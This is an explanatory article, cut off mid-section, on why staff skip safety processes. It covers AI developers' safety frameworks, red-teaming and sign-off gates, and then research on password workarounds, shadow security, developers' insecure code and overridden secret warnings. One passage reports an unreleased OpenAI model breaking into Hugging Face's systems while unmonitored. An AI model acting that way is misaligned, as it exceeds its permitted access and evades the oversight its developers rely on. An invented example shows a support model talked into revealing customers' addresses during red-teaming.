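# Why developers route around AI safety processes, and which process designs they follow

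## What are AI safety processes, and what counts as routing around them?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) require their staff to check for possible harms before releasing a system to the public, and often to monitor it afterwards. A safety process is any step a company requires for that purpose. Some take an hour, such as a form where a product team records what its model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) will do and for whom. Others take weeks and involve outside specialists. A gate is a step that staff must pass before work can continue.

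The largest developers publish safety frameworks for extreme harms. These set rules for which dangerous abilities the developers test for and which safeguards those abilities trigger. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet Californian and European law. The framework includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website has more ordinary worries, such as wrong advice about refunds or a leak of customers' addresses. Its staff might instead go through a responsible AI review, an internal assessment of a product's possible harms, such as unfairness, privacy loss or unsafe output.

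### Reviews, red-teaming and deployment checks

In a safety review, people who know a system write a description of it, its intended users and the ways it could do harm. A reviewer reads the description and approves it, returns it with questions or rejects it. In a product team, the writer is typically a product manager or an engineer, and the reviewer is typically a specialist in privacy, law or responsible AI. The quality of the review depends heavily on what the writer chooses to mention, because the reviewer may never use the system.

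Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults before release. Testers might spend days trying to talk a model into giving instructions it should refuse. They can be employees, contractors or members of the public, and increasingly they are programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company built and compared with these outsiders' efforts against its biological weapons filters. The company's goal was to match or beat the combined findings of hundreds of participants, and in October it declared the goal met.

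Red-teaming produces a list of faults. It becomes a gate only if someone has also set a rule for which faults stop a release. Without such a rule, a team can finish the test, file the results and launch anyway. OpenAI runs automated tests before deployment that indicate whether a model may have reached a new level of danger. It makes that judgment using all the available evidence, including red-teaming by human experts.

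The deployment check is the final judgment on whether to make a model available for use. Someone compares the test results with the conditions for release, confirms that the safeguards work, and signs off. The people who examine the evidence often lack the power to refuse. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI's rules forbid deployment until further safeguards reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, staff must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

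Gates used to cluster just before public release, but several now come earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards before deployment at some capability levels and during development at the most dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides precautions into three stages: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when the company's staff begin to use a model, and protection against misuse once customers have it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the review that precedes internal use.

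Outsiders have also begun to take part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose assessors evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### Who decides under one framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes fairly completely who does what. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. Its central document is the Risk Report, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

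In-house specialists carry out the assessments and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the method, and Anthropic usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders too. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. After approving the report, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

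So ordinarily two people can say no. A tester who disagrees with them can criticise the draft, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusual number of roles, since the same person approves decisions, interprets unclear wording, proposes amendments and receives reports of breaches. Anthropic has added some checks. Staff may report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, complaints about the officer go to a board member, and the board must approve amendments. About once a year, an outside reviewer also examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good, so a carefully documented but weak assessment could pass. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, welcomes the new reports but notes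 that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself.

Whether a team has skipped a safety process depends partly on when that process was due. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than at each launch. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic can therefore release a modest update between reports without breaching this policy, though the other checks that most engineers encounter may still apply.

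### An invented launch

Later sections return to this invented example. A company runs a customer-support model that answers questions about orders, refunds and accounts. A team of eight (a product manager, five engineers, a designer and a support specialist) has 15 working days to release an updated version. The department's director has promised a large client the release date.

The team must complete three steps. First, the product manager fills in a risk questionnaire of 40 questions, most of them unchanged since the last release. A responsible AI specialist reads the answers and may send them back. Next, a central red team tests the model for five working days, and the engineers may not change it during that time. Finally, the director takes two days to read the file, then signs or refuses.

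Even if everything goes well, the engineers must stop changing the model at the end of day 8, because testing fills days 9 to 13 and the sign-off takes days 14 and 15. Suppose the red team finds a serious fault, such as a way for a customer to talk the model into revealing someone else's address. The repair takes one day and the repeat test another five, so the director signs on day 21, six working days late. Nobody on the team wants to leak addresses, but from about day 9 they all know that a thorough test is the thing most likely to make them miss the date.

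### Five ways a process fails to bind

A process fails to bind when work goes ahead without the scrutiny the process is meant to provide. This can happen in at least five ways, only some of which break a rule.

The plainest form is *outright bypass*, in which a person skips a step they know they must carry out. In the example, an engineer switches the new model on for all customers on day 15 even though no one has run the repeat test. A bypass usually leaves a trace, because the company has a record of the launch but no test result.

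Staff who use a *home-made substitute* replace the official step with one of their own that they believe serves the same purpose. Security researchers use the term "shadow security" for measures that employees devise when they think they cannot follow the official ones. For example, two of the engineers might spend an afternoon trying to trick the repaired model themselves. They know the product better than the red team does and may well find real faults, but they are testing their own repair, and nobody outside the team learns what they tried.

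*Box-ticking* is completing a check on paper without doing the thinking or testing it was meant to prompt. The product manager copies last year's answers into the questionnaire, including an outdated answer about which customer records the model can read. This is probably the hardest of the five to detect from records, because the file looks the same as one filled in with care.

Sometimes staff avoid a check by using an *exemption* in the rules themselves. The company might waive the red-team test for "minor updates", and the team labels its release as one. The exemption can also be technical. If the release software requires a test result only for a new version number, an engineer can keep the old one. Many exemptions are sensible. In 2024, for example, Anthropic still required intensive red-teaming for systems open to the general public, but allowed access controls and monitoring instead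 for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. A company may also provide an override, which permits staff to bypass a check, usually with a stated reason and a record. Exemptions become a problem when staff use them for work the rule was meant to cover.

The last way is to *reinterpret or rewrite the rule* so that the team fully complies from then on. The director decides that the sign-off given in spring covers the whole product line, or changes the procedure so that the red team may test after launch.

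Lateness, reinterpretation and rewriting can occur together, as Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy illustrates. The findings, from October 2024, are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. They had also replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring the company to amend the policy first. The new version resolved the ambiguity and lengthened the testing interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval led to rushed tests. The company judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal. A sceptic will notice that Anthropic extended a deadline it had missed. That is accurate, as is Anthropic's explanation, but the three days matter less than whether the longer interval led to better tests.

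People disagree about how far a company is bound by the earlier wording of its policy. In the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider points out that the company had always been free to revise its policy, but concedes that readers could easily have taken it for a binding promise. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company won't keep in practice, but worries that competitors will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company may rewrite a rule to fix it or to avoid it, and telling which requires knowing why the rule changed, who approved the change and whether the old rule was about to stop something.

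### Mistakes, engineers and executives

None of the five includes honest error, where people meant to apply a safeguard properly and got it wrong. The red team in the example might test the wrong version because somebody mislabelled a file. Honest error also includes misjudgment. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, monitoring was not running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If so, nobody evaded a check. Whether a failure was an error or an evasion depends on what people knew at the time, which outsiders can rarely establish, and a company has an obvious interest in calling an evasion a mistake.

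The motive and the remedy also depend on who departs from the process. An engineer who skips the repeat test breaks a rule that somebody else made and that the engineer cannot change. The likely motive is friction, meaning the time, effort and interruption that a safety step imposes on the person who carries it out, so a quicker test would help. A director who cuts the test from five days to two breaks no rule, because the director has the authority to change it. The director loses no working hours to the test and is more likely to be thinking of the client, a competitor or the quarter's revenue. A quicker test would do little about a director who is free to shorten that one as well, so the remedy has to address who may change the rule and who must be told.

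Executives can also lengthen a check. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Decisions at the two levels also interact. The director who promised the date made the engineer's choice on day 15 much harder, even if only the engineer's name later appears in the record.

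### The idea of usable security

The longest-running research on why staff skip protective steps comes from usable security, a branch of computer security that studies how people deal with security measures and how to make those measures workable. Suppose a company makes its employees choose a new, complicated password every month and then finds the passwords on notes stuck to their screens. The traditional response is to blame the employees and send them on a course. A usable security researcher would also look for faults in the rule, by asking how many passwords each employee has to remember, how often they must type them, and what happens to their work when they forget one.

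This method of inquiry does not excuse everybody, since some people are careless and a few are dishonest. But the number of teams that skip a step helps show whether the cause is the people or the process. If one team in ten launches without the red-team test, its manager is a reasonable place to start. If seven in ten do, replacing all of their managers would probably change little by next year, because the test would still take five days out of fifteen.

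## Why do well-meaning employees break security rules?

In the 1990s, most research on password security concerned technical protection, and few researchers checked whether the rules were workable for employees. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents skipped the question about writing passwords down, and everyone who answered it admitted to doing so in some form. The 50% that Adams and Sasse report is therefore the minimum for this group.

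Many of these people had several passwords and had to change them often, in some cases every month. They numbered them (name1, name2, name3), but these were easy to confuse, so they ended up writing them down. Employees also resisted rules that clashed with the way they worked. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for work that teams did together, when its employees wanted shared ones. Employees at the construction firm firmly rejected group passwords for personal material such as email.

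Employees also broke rules out of ignorance. Security departments told staff as little as possible, for fear that leaked information would help attackers. Employees had to decide for themselves what was safe, and one thought a stranger was unlikely to guess a wife's maiden name.

Adams and Sasse describe the result as a vicious circle. People work around a demanding rule and then think less of security in general. The security department notices the workarounds, concludes that its colleagues are careless, and brings in stricter, even more demanding rules. This can happen without anyone being lazy or malicious. The best evidence against plain carelessness is from the construction firm. Security there was poor and the threats were easy to see, and staff took exemplary care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse compared only two companies, though, so they could not separate the effect of visible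 threats from that of other differences between the companies.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

Adams and Sasse wanted companies to explain the dangers better. Ten years later, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, doubted that more explanation would help. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that people who ignore security advice often make a sensible economic choice, because following the advice burdens them more than the attacks do.

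Suppose a piece of advice lowers a person's yearly chance of suffering an attack by Δp, and a victim loses H in an attack. Following the advice then saves the average person Δp × H a year. If the effort it takes is worth more than that, the advice does more harm than good. Herley complained that security experts seemed to check only whether advice reduced the risk at all.

He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes per person per year, or just under one second a day. Any advice that takes each user longer than that a day to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

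Herley then applied the test to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. He put American losses at about $60 million a year, which banks usually refunded to the victims. That is 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which someone on the minimum wage earns in under three minutes. If all of these adults spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, around 265 times the phishing losses.

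Herley agreed that strong passwords are better than weak ones, but he objected to experts who treated other people's time as if it had no value. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) builds on his work and earlier studies with a formal way to identify the costs and benefits of any advice about passwords and logins.

Herley's argument is weakest on data. He acknowledged that hardly anyone knew how often weak or reused passwords led to break-ins, so the benefit of some rules was unknown rather than small. The argument also works best when the harm is modest and falls on the person who takes the precaution. At a company, the harm that a safety check prevents rarely falls on the person who does the check. If three hours of an engineer's work lowers by one percentage point the chance of a leak that would take an hour from each of 10,000 customers, the expected saving is 100 hours,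 and the check easily passes Herley's test. But the customers get that saving, so an engineer who considers only their own time will still skip the check. This is a reason to pay for that time rather than abolish the check.

### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) described how such costs add up at work. They asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the costs and benefits they perceived for themselves and for the company. They also depended on costs the employees anticipated, so a form's bad reputation might deter someone who has never filled it in.

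A single small security demand seldom causes trouble, but the effort of complying adds up from task to task. Employees will accept only a limited amount of this unrewarded effort, called the compliance budget. Beyond that limit, they start to skip steps or look for ways around them.

Suppose an engineer in the launch example will tolerate five hours of unrewarded checks before the release. Four tasks arrive in this order:

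| Task | Hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Answer technical questions for the risk questionnaire | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Complete the yearly security training | 1 | 2.5 |
| Record who may read the test data | 2 | 4.5 |
| Try the red team's attack on the repaired model | 3 | 7.5 |

The engineer has half an hour left after the first three tasks and skips the fourth, the only one that could reveal that the model still discloses customers' addresses. If that task had come first, the engineer would have done it and probably skipped some of the paperwork instead.

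The company could fix this by dropping the questionnaire and the training, which would bring the total down to exactly five hours. Speeding up the attack test alone would achieve much less, because the test would have to shrink from three hours to 30 minutes to have the same effect. The company could also schedule the test's three hours as ordinary paid work, so that they no longer count against the budget. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze, similarly suggests that security staff negotiate official working time for training, because employees often have to find the time themselves and defend it to their managers. Beautement and colleagues also thought that companies should first accept that the budget is limited and then use it where compliance matters most.

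Real people are less mechanical than this engineer. They may save some effort for an important check they see coming, or stay late because they are worried. The theory also fits every possible outcome if the only sign of an empty budget is that someone stopped complying. A fair test would give similar employees different amounts of paperwork and then count how many complete the same final check. The 17 interviews cannot provide that comparison.

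The idea is still in use. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), a study of computing students, discusses it alongside "security fatigue", the weariness that comes from constant warnings and password demands. The two can look the same to an observer, but a tired employee may miss a warning without ever considering whether obeying it is worth the effort.

### What employees do instead

In *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) analysed 126 interviews from the American and British parts of an energy company, along with 1,256 survey responses. Most interviewees said that people broke security rules in the company's day-to-day work.

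Employees often break security rules because following them is slow. Half of the employees shared passwords when a colleague needed access, because changing permissions "would take ages". Some managers considered it normal for newcomers to use somebody else's account until their own was ready. Fifty-three percent of the employees had put sensitive files on personal, unencrypted memory sticks, which were quicker than the company's encrypted ones.

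Other employees could not comply because their encrypted sticks were too small for the files or their network drives were full. Still others misjudged the danger, thinking, for example, that the Windows password protected the files on a stolen laptop, when it only controlled who could log in.

The survey shows how people chose when they did see the danger. In one scenario, a team had to share restricted files before a deadline, but arranging access would take about a week. Employees chose from four options, all of which broke the rules. The most popular, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list. Respondents rated this the second most serious of the four breaches, at four out of five. In their comments, most described a missed deadline as certain and severe, but the security risk as only a possibility. Because every option was a breach, the result shows which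 one people preferred but not how many would have waited a week for access.

### Shadow security

While analysing the energy company's interviews, Kirlappos noticed that many of the people who broke the rules were still trying to protect the company. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) followed this up by analysing 118 interviews, and they named these employees' home-made precautions "shadow security". Their paper builds on the earlier analysis, so it does not independently confirm those findings.

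All 118 employees understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. One had a colleague who turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked. The precautions were sincere, but they covered only the risks that employees knew about:

| What employees did | What it protected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied files to an unencrypted stick and deleted them afterwards | A casual finder of the stick would see nothing | Recovery software can restore deleted files |
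| Wrote passwords on paper and locked the paper in a desk | Passers-by could not read them | One employee probably kept the laptop in the same desk |
| Lent a login to a new colleague | Work could start, with a person they trusted | The system's records name the wrong person |
| Worked on laptop copies and returned them to the network later | The shared version stayed up to date | A thief could read files on an unencrypted laptop |

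The two engineers in the launch example who test their own repair would fit in this table, because they would miss any trick they hadn't thought of.

Slow support caused much of this. One interviewee described a newcomer who waited about four months for access and received it when he was about to leave. Employees went to their local managers for advice and permission instead, but the three managers in the sample said they had received no security training, so each team could develop its own habits. Eight people said that the company ignored the concerns they raised. When employees who feel ignored stop complaining, a security department can easily mistake their silence for a sign that its rules work.

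*"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) describes more of these practices at a different organisation, so they were not limited to one energy company.

### From interviews to large surveys

Interviewing thousands of employees at a big company would take too long, so Beautement, Becker and colleagues (2016) turned real dilemmas from interviews into a questionnaire for *Productive Security* and gave it to employees of a large multinational. They found important differences between groups of staff, and the company used the results when setting its policy.

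*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) reanalysed 608 responses from one of these surveys, grouping employees by how actively they supported security and by four outlooks on risk: hierarchist, individualist, egalitarian and fatalist. The mix varied considerably between the company's divisions. According to a summary of the same work, Bentham's Gaze's *Find Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (2017), 45% of the most security-minded employees were hierarchists, who tend to look to official rules. In a group of about 80 people at another level, only 26% were hierarchists, and 70% were individualists or fatalists.

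If employees differ this much, the same check may feel easy in one department and intolerable in the next. Companies often appoint "security champions" to promote the policy among their colleagues. Becker and colleagues argue that companies should also recruit people who question the policy, since those people know where it gets in the way. As in the earlier survey, every answer to the scenarios involved some breach or drawback, so the results show how people resolve a conflict between work and security, but not how often they face one.

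### Punishment, excuses and beliefs

Other researchers explain rule-breaking mainly through deterrence rather than effort. Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that people obey when they expect violations to bring swift, certain and severe punishment. If so, a company should watch its staff more closely and discipline offenders. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of the research, points out that no company can easily monitor everything or discipline large numbers of people. Pressure can also cause delay, because employees who resent a rule may wait until the last moment to comply.

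Kirlappos and colleagues mention an extreme case from an unpublished study. A company publicly declared that breaking any of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal. Enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month. The case suggests that mass punishment is impractical, but it does not refute deterrence theory, which also implies that empty threats fail. Kirlappos and colleagues still expect visible punishment to discourage people from knowingly abusing trust.

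Sanctions also have a place in the compliance budget. Beautement and colleagues listed them with design, culture and monitoring as four ways to influence an employee's decision. To an employee, a likely penalty is one more disadvantage of breaking the rule. The accounts differ most clearly where compliance is impossible. If a memory stick is too small for the job, threatening dismissal does not help the employee comply. Becker and colleagues also cite a survey of earlier research in which values and norms predicted compliance better than sanctions and rewards did.

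Neutralisation theory, also from criminology, is the idea that people who accept a rule in general can still break it if they find an excuse that keeps their conscience clear. They may say that nobody got hurt, that they had no choice, or that they owed it to their colleagues. The interviews contain many such remarks. In the thesis *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos (2016) counts 90 of the 118 employees as justifying a breach by its benefit to their productive work. That benefit could be the reason for the breach, as the cost account suggests, or an excuse for it, as neutralisation theory suggests. The employees' remarks fit both explanations because they spoke after the event.

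If effort is the cause, people should start to comply when a rule becomes easier, but if they mainly want to avoid the rule and then find reasons, many should switch to a new excuse. The interviews offer a little evidence for effort. Nineteen employees said they behaved securely when it took almost no effort or came with another part of the job. One office, for example, was introducing shared desks, so nobody could leave papers out overnight. Shadow security also suggests that effort matters, because a person who only wanted an excuse would have little reason to lock up a list of passwords. Nobody in these interview studies randomly gave some employees an easier rule and compared them with the rest, which would be much better evidence. Beris, Beautement and Sasse, in *Employee Rule Breakers, Excuse Makers and Security Champions*, partly combine the approaches by sorting employees by how well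 they understand the risks and how they feel about security.

Protection motivation theory, which psychologists first developed in the 1970s, explains how people's beliefs about a threat and their ability to deal with it affect whether they protect themselves. People consider how serious and likely the threat is, whether the recommended action would help, and whether they could carry it out. Companies that favour this explanation tend to invest in training and warnings. But the theory also includes the effort of protecting oneself and the rewards of not bothering, so it overlaps with the explanation that employees break rules because following them takes too much effort.

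Mistaken beliefs explain employees' choice of workaround better than their decision to use one. Those who wrongly trusted file deletion had usually turned to an ordinary USB stick because the official one was slow, missing or too small. In the scenario with the restricted archive, employees favoured an option they themselves rated as a serious breach. Training might have led them to a safer workaround, but they would still have had to wait a week for access.

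### How far to trust what employees say

These findings depend heavily on what people told researchers about themselves. The company in the shadow security study advertised for volunteers in its newsletter, and the researchers booked the first 120 who replied. Each received the equivalent of $40, and the head of information security promised them anonymity, which probably made them franker. But employees with a grievance may have been quicker to volunteer, and few people like to admit to an interviewer that they couldn't be bothered to follow a rule when they can blame a deadline.

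The counts are less reliable than they look. In the 2014 paper, 13 of the 118 employees mentioned people using colleagues' accounts because access took too long to set up. In Kirlappos's thesis, which draws on the same interviews, the number is 61. The number who described problems with time also rose, from 47 in the paper to 88 in the thesis. Researchers have to decide which remarks belong to which category, and evidently those decisions can change a great deal between analyses. The interviews are good evidence that a practice exists and of how people justify it, but not of how common it is.

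Surveys also have problems. ENISA's *Technical Annex* (2018), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes a review of 688 survey-based publications on security behaviour. Almost all the behaviour was self-reported, and only a quarter of the studies met basic scientific criteria. Many studies linked certain attitudes to more rule-breaking and treated the attitudes as the cause. But an unworkable rule could produce both the bad attitude and the breach. This weakens much of the support for explanations based on employees' beliefs and character.

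The reviewers, Becker and Sasse, are hardly neutral, since both think employees break rules because complying takes too much effort. Sasse also co-wrote the 1999 password study, the compliance budget paper and most of the interview studies that support this explanation. Herley reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of evidence, though he drew on Sasse's work and wrote about bank customers rather than employees.

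Company records would help settle some of these questions because, unlike interviews, they do not depend on people's memory or honesty. In the launch example, comparing the release log with the red team's results would show how many releases went ahead without the official test.

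## Why do software developers skip security work?

Programmers leave records of much of what they do. Anyone can inspect a public project's code to see which safeguards its developers use, and a company can check its logs to see how often its developers dismiss a warning. Researchers have also hired programmers for jobs that called for security and examined the code they delivered.

Developers also have more power to bypass checks than most employees. An office worker who finds the encrypted memory stick too slow can use another stick, but usually can't switch off the company's encryption. In the launch example, an engineer who controls the release software could delete the setting that requires a test result, perhaps in a minute. Developers' omissions also put more at risk than the files on one unencrypted stick. A programmer who stores passwords carelessly endangers every customer with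 an account.

A typical programmer is not a specialist in cryptography and cannot be expected to avoid every pitfall in it. In *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), Green and Smith wrote that the designers of cryptographic libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use for encryption, believed such skilled people should know better. Green and Smith argued that security experts should treat ordinary developers as the main users of these libraries and make the libraries easier to use correctly. Adams and Sasse had made a similar argument about office workers and passwords.

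They proposed ten principles for doing so. Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid later analysed more than 2,400 questions and answers about seven cryptographic libraries on a programmers' help site. They identified 17 kinds of usability problem and four signs that a library was ignoring the principles. But people who post such questions are already trying to use the library, so this evidence can't explain why other developers never try.

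### Storing passwords when nobody mentions security

A well-built website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of characters that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the database has to guess passwords and hash each guess. Good methods slow this down by adding a random value to each password and repeating the calculation many times.

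Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to write the registration code for a social network. The students had a working day and could look up anything online. Ten were told to store the passwords securely. The other ten thought they were testing programming frameworks, the ready-made code that developers build websites on, and their instructions did not mention security.

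None of the students without the security instruction stored the passwords securely. Of the ten who had it, seven at least hashed the passwords, and four of them scored 6 out of 7 for security, which the researchers considered good industry practice.

Lack of knowledge explains little of the difference. Five of the students without the instruction used Spring, a framework with a built-in tool for hashing passwords. All five showed a good understanding of hashing in later interviews, but none had used the tool. A student who had the instruction but could not explain hashing correctly scored six points by using Spring's tool, although his registration code did not work. Another student with the instruction stored the passwords in plain text anyway and explained, "I'm lazy." Eight of the ten uninstructed students said that the task had not required security or that they hadn't known it did.

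These results limit what Green and Smith's proposal can achieve alone, because an easier tool helps only developers who look for it. Among the students who were given the instruction, three of the five who used Spring scored six points, compared with one of the five who had to build the protection themselves. The difference is consistent with Green and Smith's argument, but the groups are far too small to settle it.

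Students in a laboratory also know that no real accounts are at risk. Across this study and a later one with 20 more students, 15 of the 28 who added no security said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, put that claim to the test. They posed as a start-up whose developer had just left, and hired freelancers online to finish the registration code for €100 or €200. Forty-three delivered working code. The researchers excluded one from the statistics because he had suspected a study. The other 42 first delivered the following:

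| How the first version stored passwords | Client asked for security | Client did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 | 14 |
| Reversible encoding or encryption | 5 | 3 |
| Hashed | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 21 |

Asking developers for security made plain-text password storage much rarer, but it did not give them the knowledge to store passwords securely. Five of the developers whom the client had asked for security used a reversible method such as Base64, which anyone can decode. Of the 13 who hashed the passwords, only five scored six points. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also describes developers who stored passwords insecurely while believing that they were following best practice.

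When a freelancer delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. One freelancer called this "a piece of cake" and added an outdated kind of hashing ten minutes later. Another asked for an extra €20. When the job offer mentioned security, 14 of 20 developers accepted it at €200, but only 11 of 31 did at €100. The higher fee had no clear effect on how secure the code was, though with about ten people in each group, the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

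A freelancer who adds protection the client hasn't requested is doing unpaid work. In terms of the compliance budget, a request makes that effort part of the job. The freelancers' own accounts don't reliably show what they do without a request. Thirty said they would store passwords securely even if nobody asked, but 14 of them had initially delivered insecure code.

This experiment is better evidence about professionals than the student studies, because the freelancers thought they had a real client. But the job was small and for a stranger, and they had no colleagues who might review their code, as they might at a company. Several students had said they would expect a supervisor or security expert at a company to check for security problems. That is reasonable if somebody has that job, but if the supervisor assumes the programmer has handled it, the passwords stay in plain text.

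Company employees describe similar priorities. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners from 15 companies for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*. Twenty-two agreed that security features were important but came after functionality, and seven said that customers saw no business value in them. Because these interviewees already knew that security mattered, a reminder would probably help less than a customer or manager willing to pay for it. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, computer science associations and referrals, so the proportions may not hold for other companies.

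### What public projects leave out

A missing safeguard may look the same in the code whether its developer had never heard of it or had decided against it. But the reason determines what would help, as the repeat test in the launch example illustrates:

| Reason | What an engineer might think | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I didn't know a repair needed another test." | Telling the engineer |
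| Perceived irrelevance | "We changed one line, so the test doesn't matter." | Explaining the danger, or exempting harmless changes |
| Cost | "The test takes five days and we launch tomorrow." | A quicker test or a later launch |
| False alarms (warnings about something harmless) | "That test keeps reporting leaks that aren't real." | A more accurate test |

In *Action Required* (2026), Kubo, Kanei and colleagues looked for the first three of these reasons among users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its GitHub Actions service automatically builds, tests and releases software. An attacker who gains control of this process can steal passwords or slip malicious code into a product. GitHub recommends 16 precautions, and the researchers checked for five of them in 338,812 public projects. They also surveyed 102 developers and asked those who did not take a precaution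 why not.

The second column below shows the share of projects that took each precaution, excluding projects to which it did not apply. The last three columns show the most common reasons surveyed developers gave for not taking it.

| Precaution | Projects | Unaware of it | Unnecessary or too strict | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep text from outsiders out of commands | 52.9% | 50.0% | 31.6% | 5.3% |
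| Fix outside components to a safe version | 16.2% | 21.3% | 30.7% | 25.3% |
| Get automatic update requests from Dependabot | 10.7% | 36.2% | 25.5% | 8.5% |
| Name reviewers for particular files | 7.1% | 41.4% | 40.0% | 4.3% |
| Run Scorecard, which rates a project's security | 0.6% | 71.6% | 20.5% | 1.1% |

Ignorance was the most common reason for skipping each precaution except fixing components to a safe version. The figures in that row are for the strictest form, in which a project names one exact copy of each component. This would have protected projects in 2025, when an attacker altered a popular component to expose its users' passwords and keys. But developers have to update the reference whenever the component changes, and a quarter of those who did not use this method objected to the upkeep.

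Upkeep may matter more than the table suggests. Developers who have never heard of a precaution can't complain about the work it involves, and "too strict" may partly mean "too much effort". When the researchers asked what mattered in adopting any precaution, 79.4% of respondents chose low upkeep, far more than chose any other factor. On average, 46.8% of those who had been unaware of a precaution said they would now adopt it. That is only an intention, and the experience with freelancers is a reason to treat it cautiously.

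Some developers were right that a precaution was irrelevant. One did not name reviewers because the project had no other maintainers. Three others rejected Dependabot because they thought it did not support their programming language, but the language does not matter when Dependabot is used for GitHub Actions. Another 20,170 projects already had a Dependabot settings file but had not extended it to GitHub Actions. Their developers evidently knew about the tool, so a general awareness campaign would not have addressed the problem.

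Organisations' projects were more likely than personal ones to name reviewers and use Scorecard or Dependabot. Kubo and colleagues suggest that an organisation's rules may encourage this, but organisations may also have more people to do the work. Personal projects did slightly better at keeping outsiders' text out of commands and pinning components to specific versions.

The main strength of this evidence is its size, but public projects range from hobbies to major companies' products, so the low rates don't measure how often employees skip a step their employer requires. The rates also understate protection somewhat, because some developers used other tools for the same purpose. The survey included 47 company employees and 43 freelancers or independent developers, but only about 6% of the people invited completed it.

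### Overriding a warning about a secret

False alarms are easier to study at a company where developers must respond to warnings. Programs log in to other services with passwords and digital keys, which developers call secrets. If a developer writes a secret into the code, everyone who can read the code can use it. The secret can remain in the project's history even after the developer deletes it.

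*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studied an unnamed American software company that scans code for secrets as its developers upload it. The tool blocks suspicious uploads, and the developer can then remove the secret, abandon the upload or override the warning. The company permits overrides because the tool makes mistakes, and later scans look for real secrets that get through. Over a year, developers overrode 51.4% of roughly 140,000 warnings.

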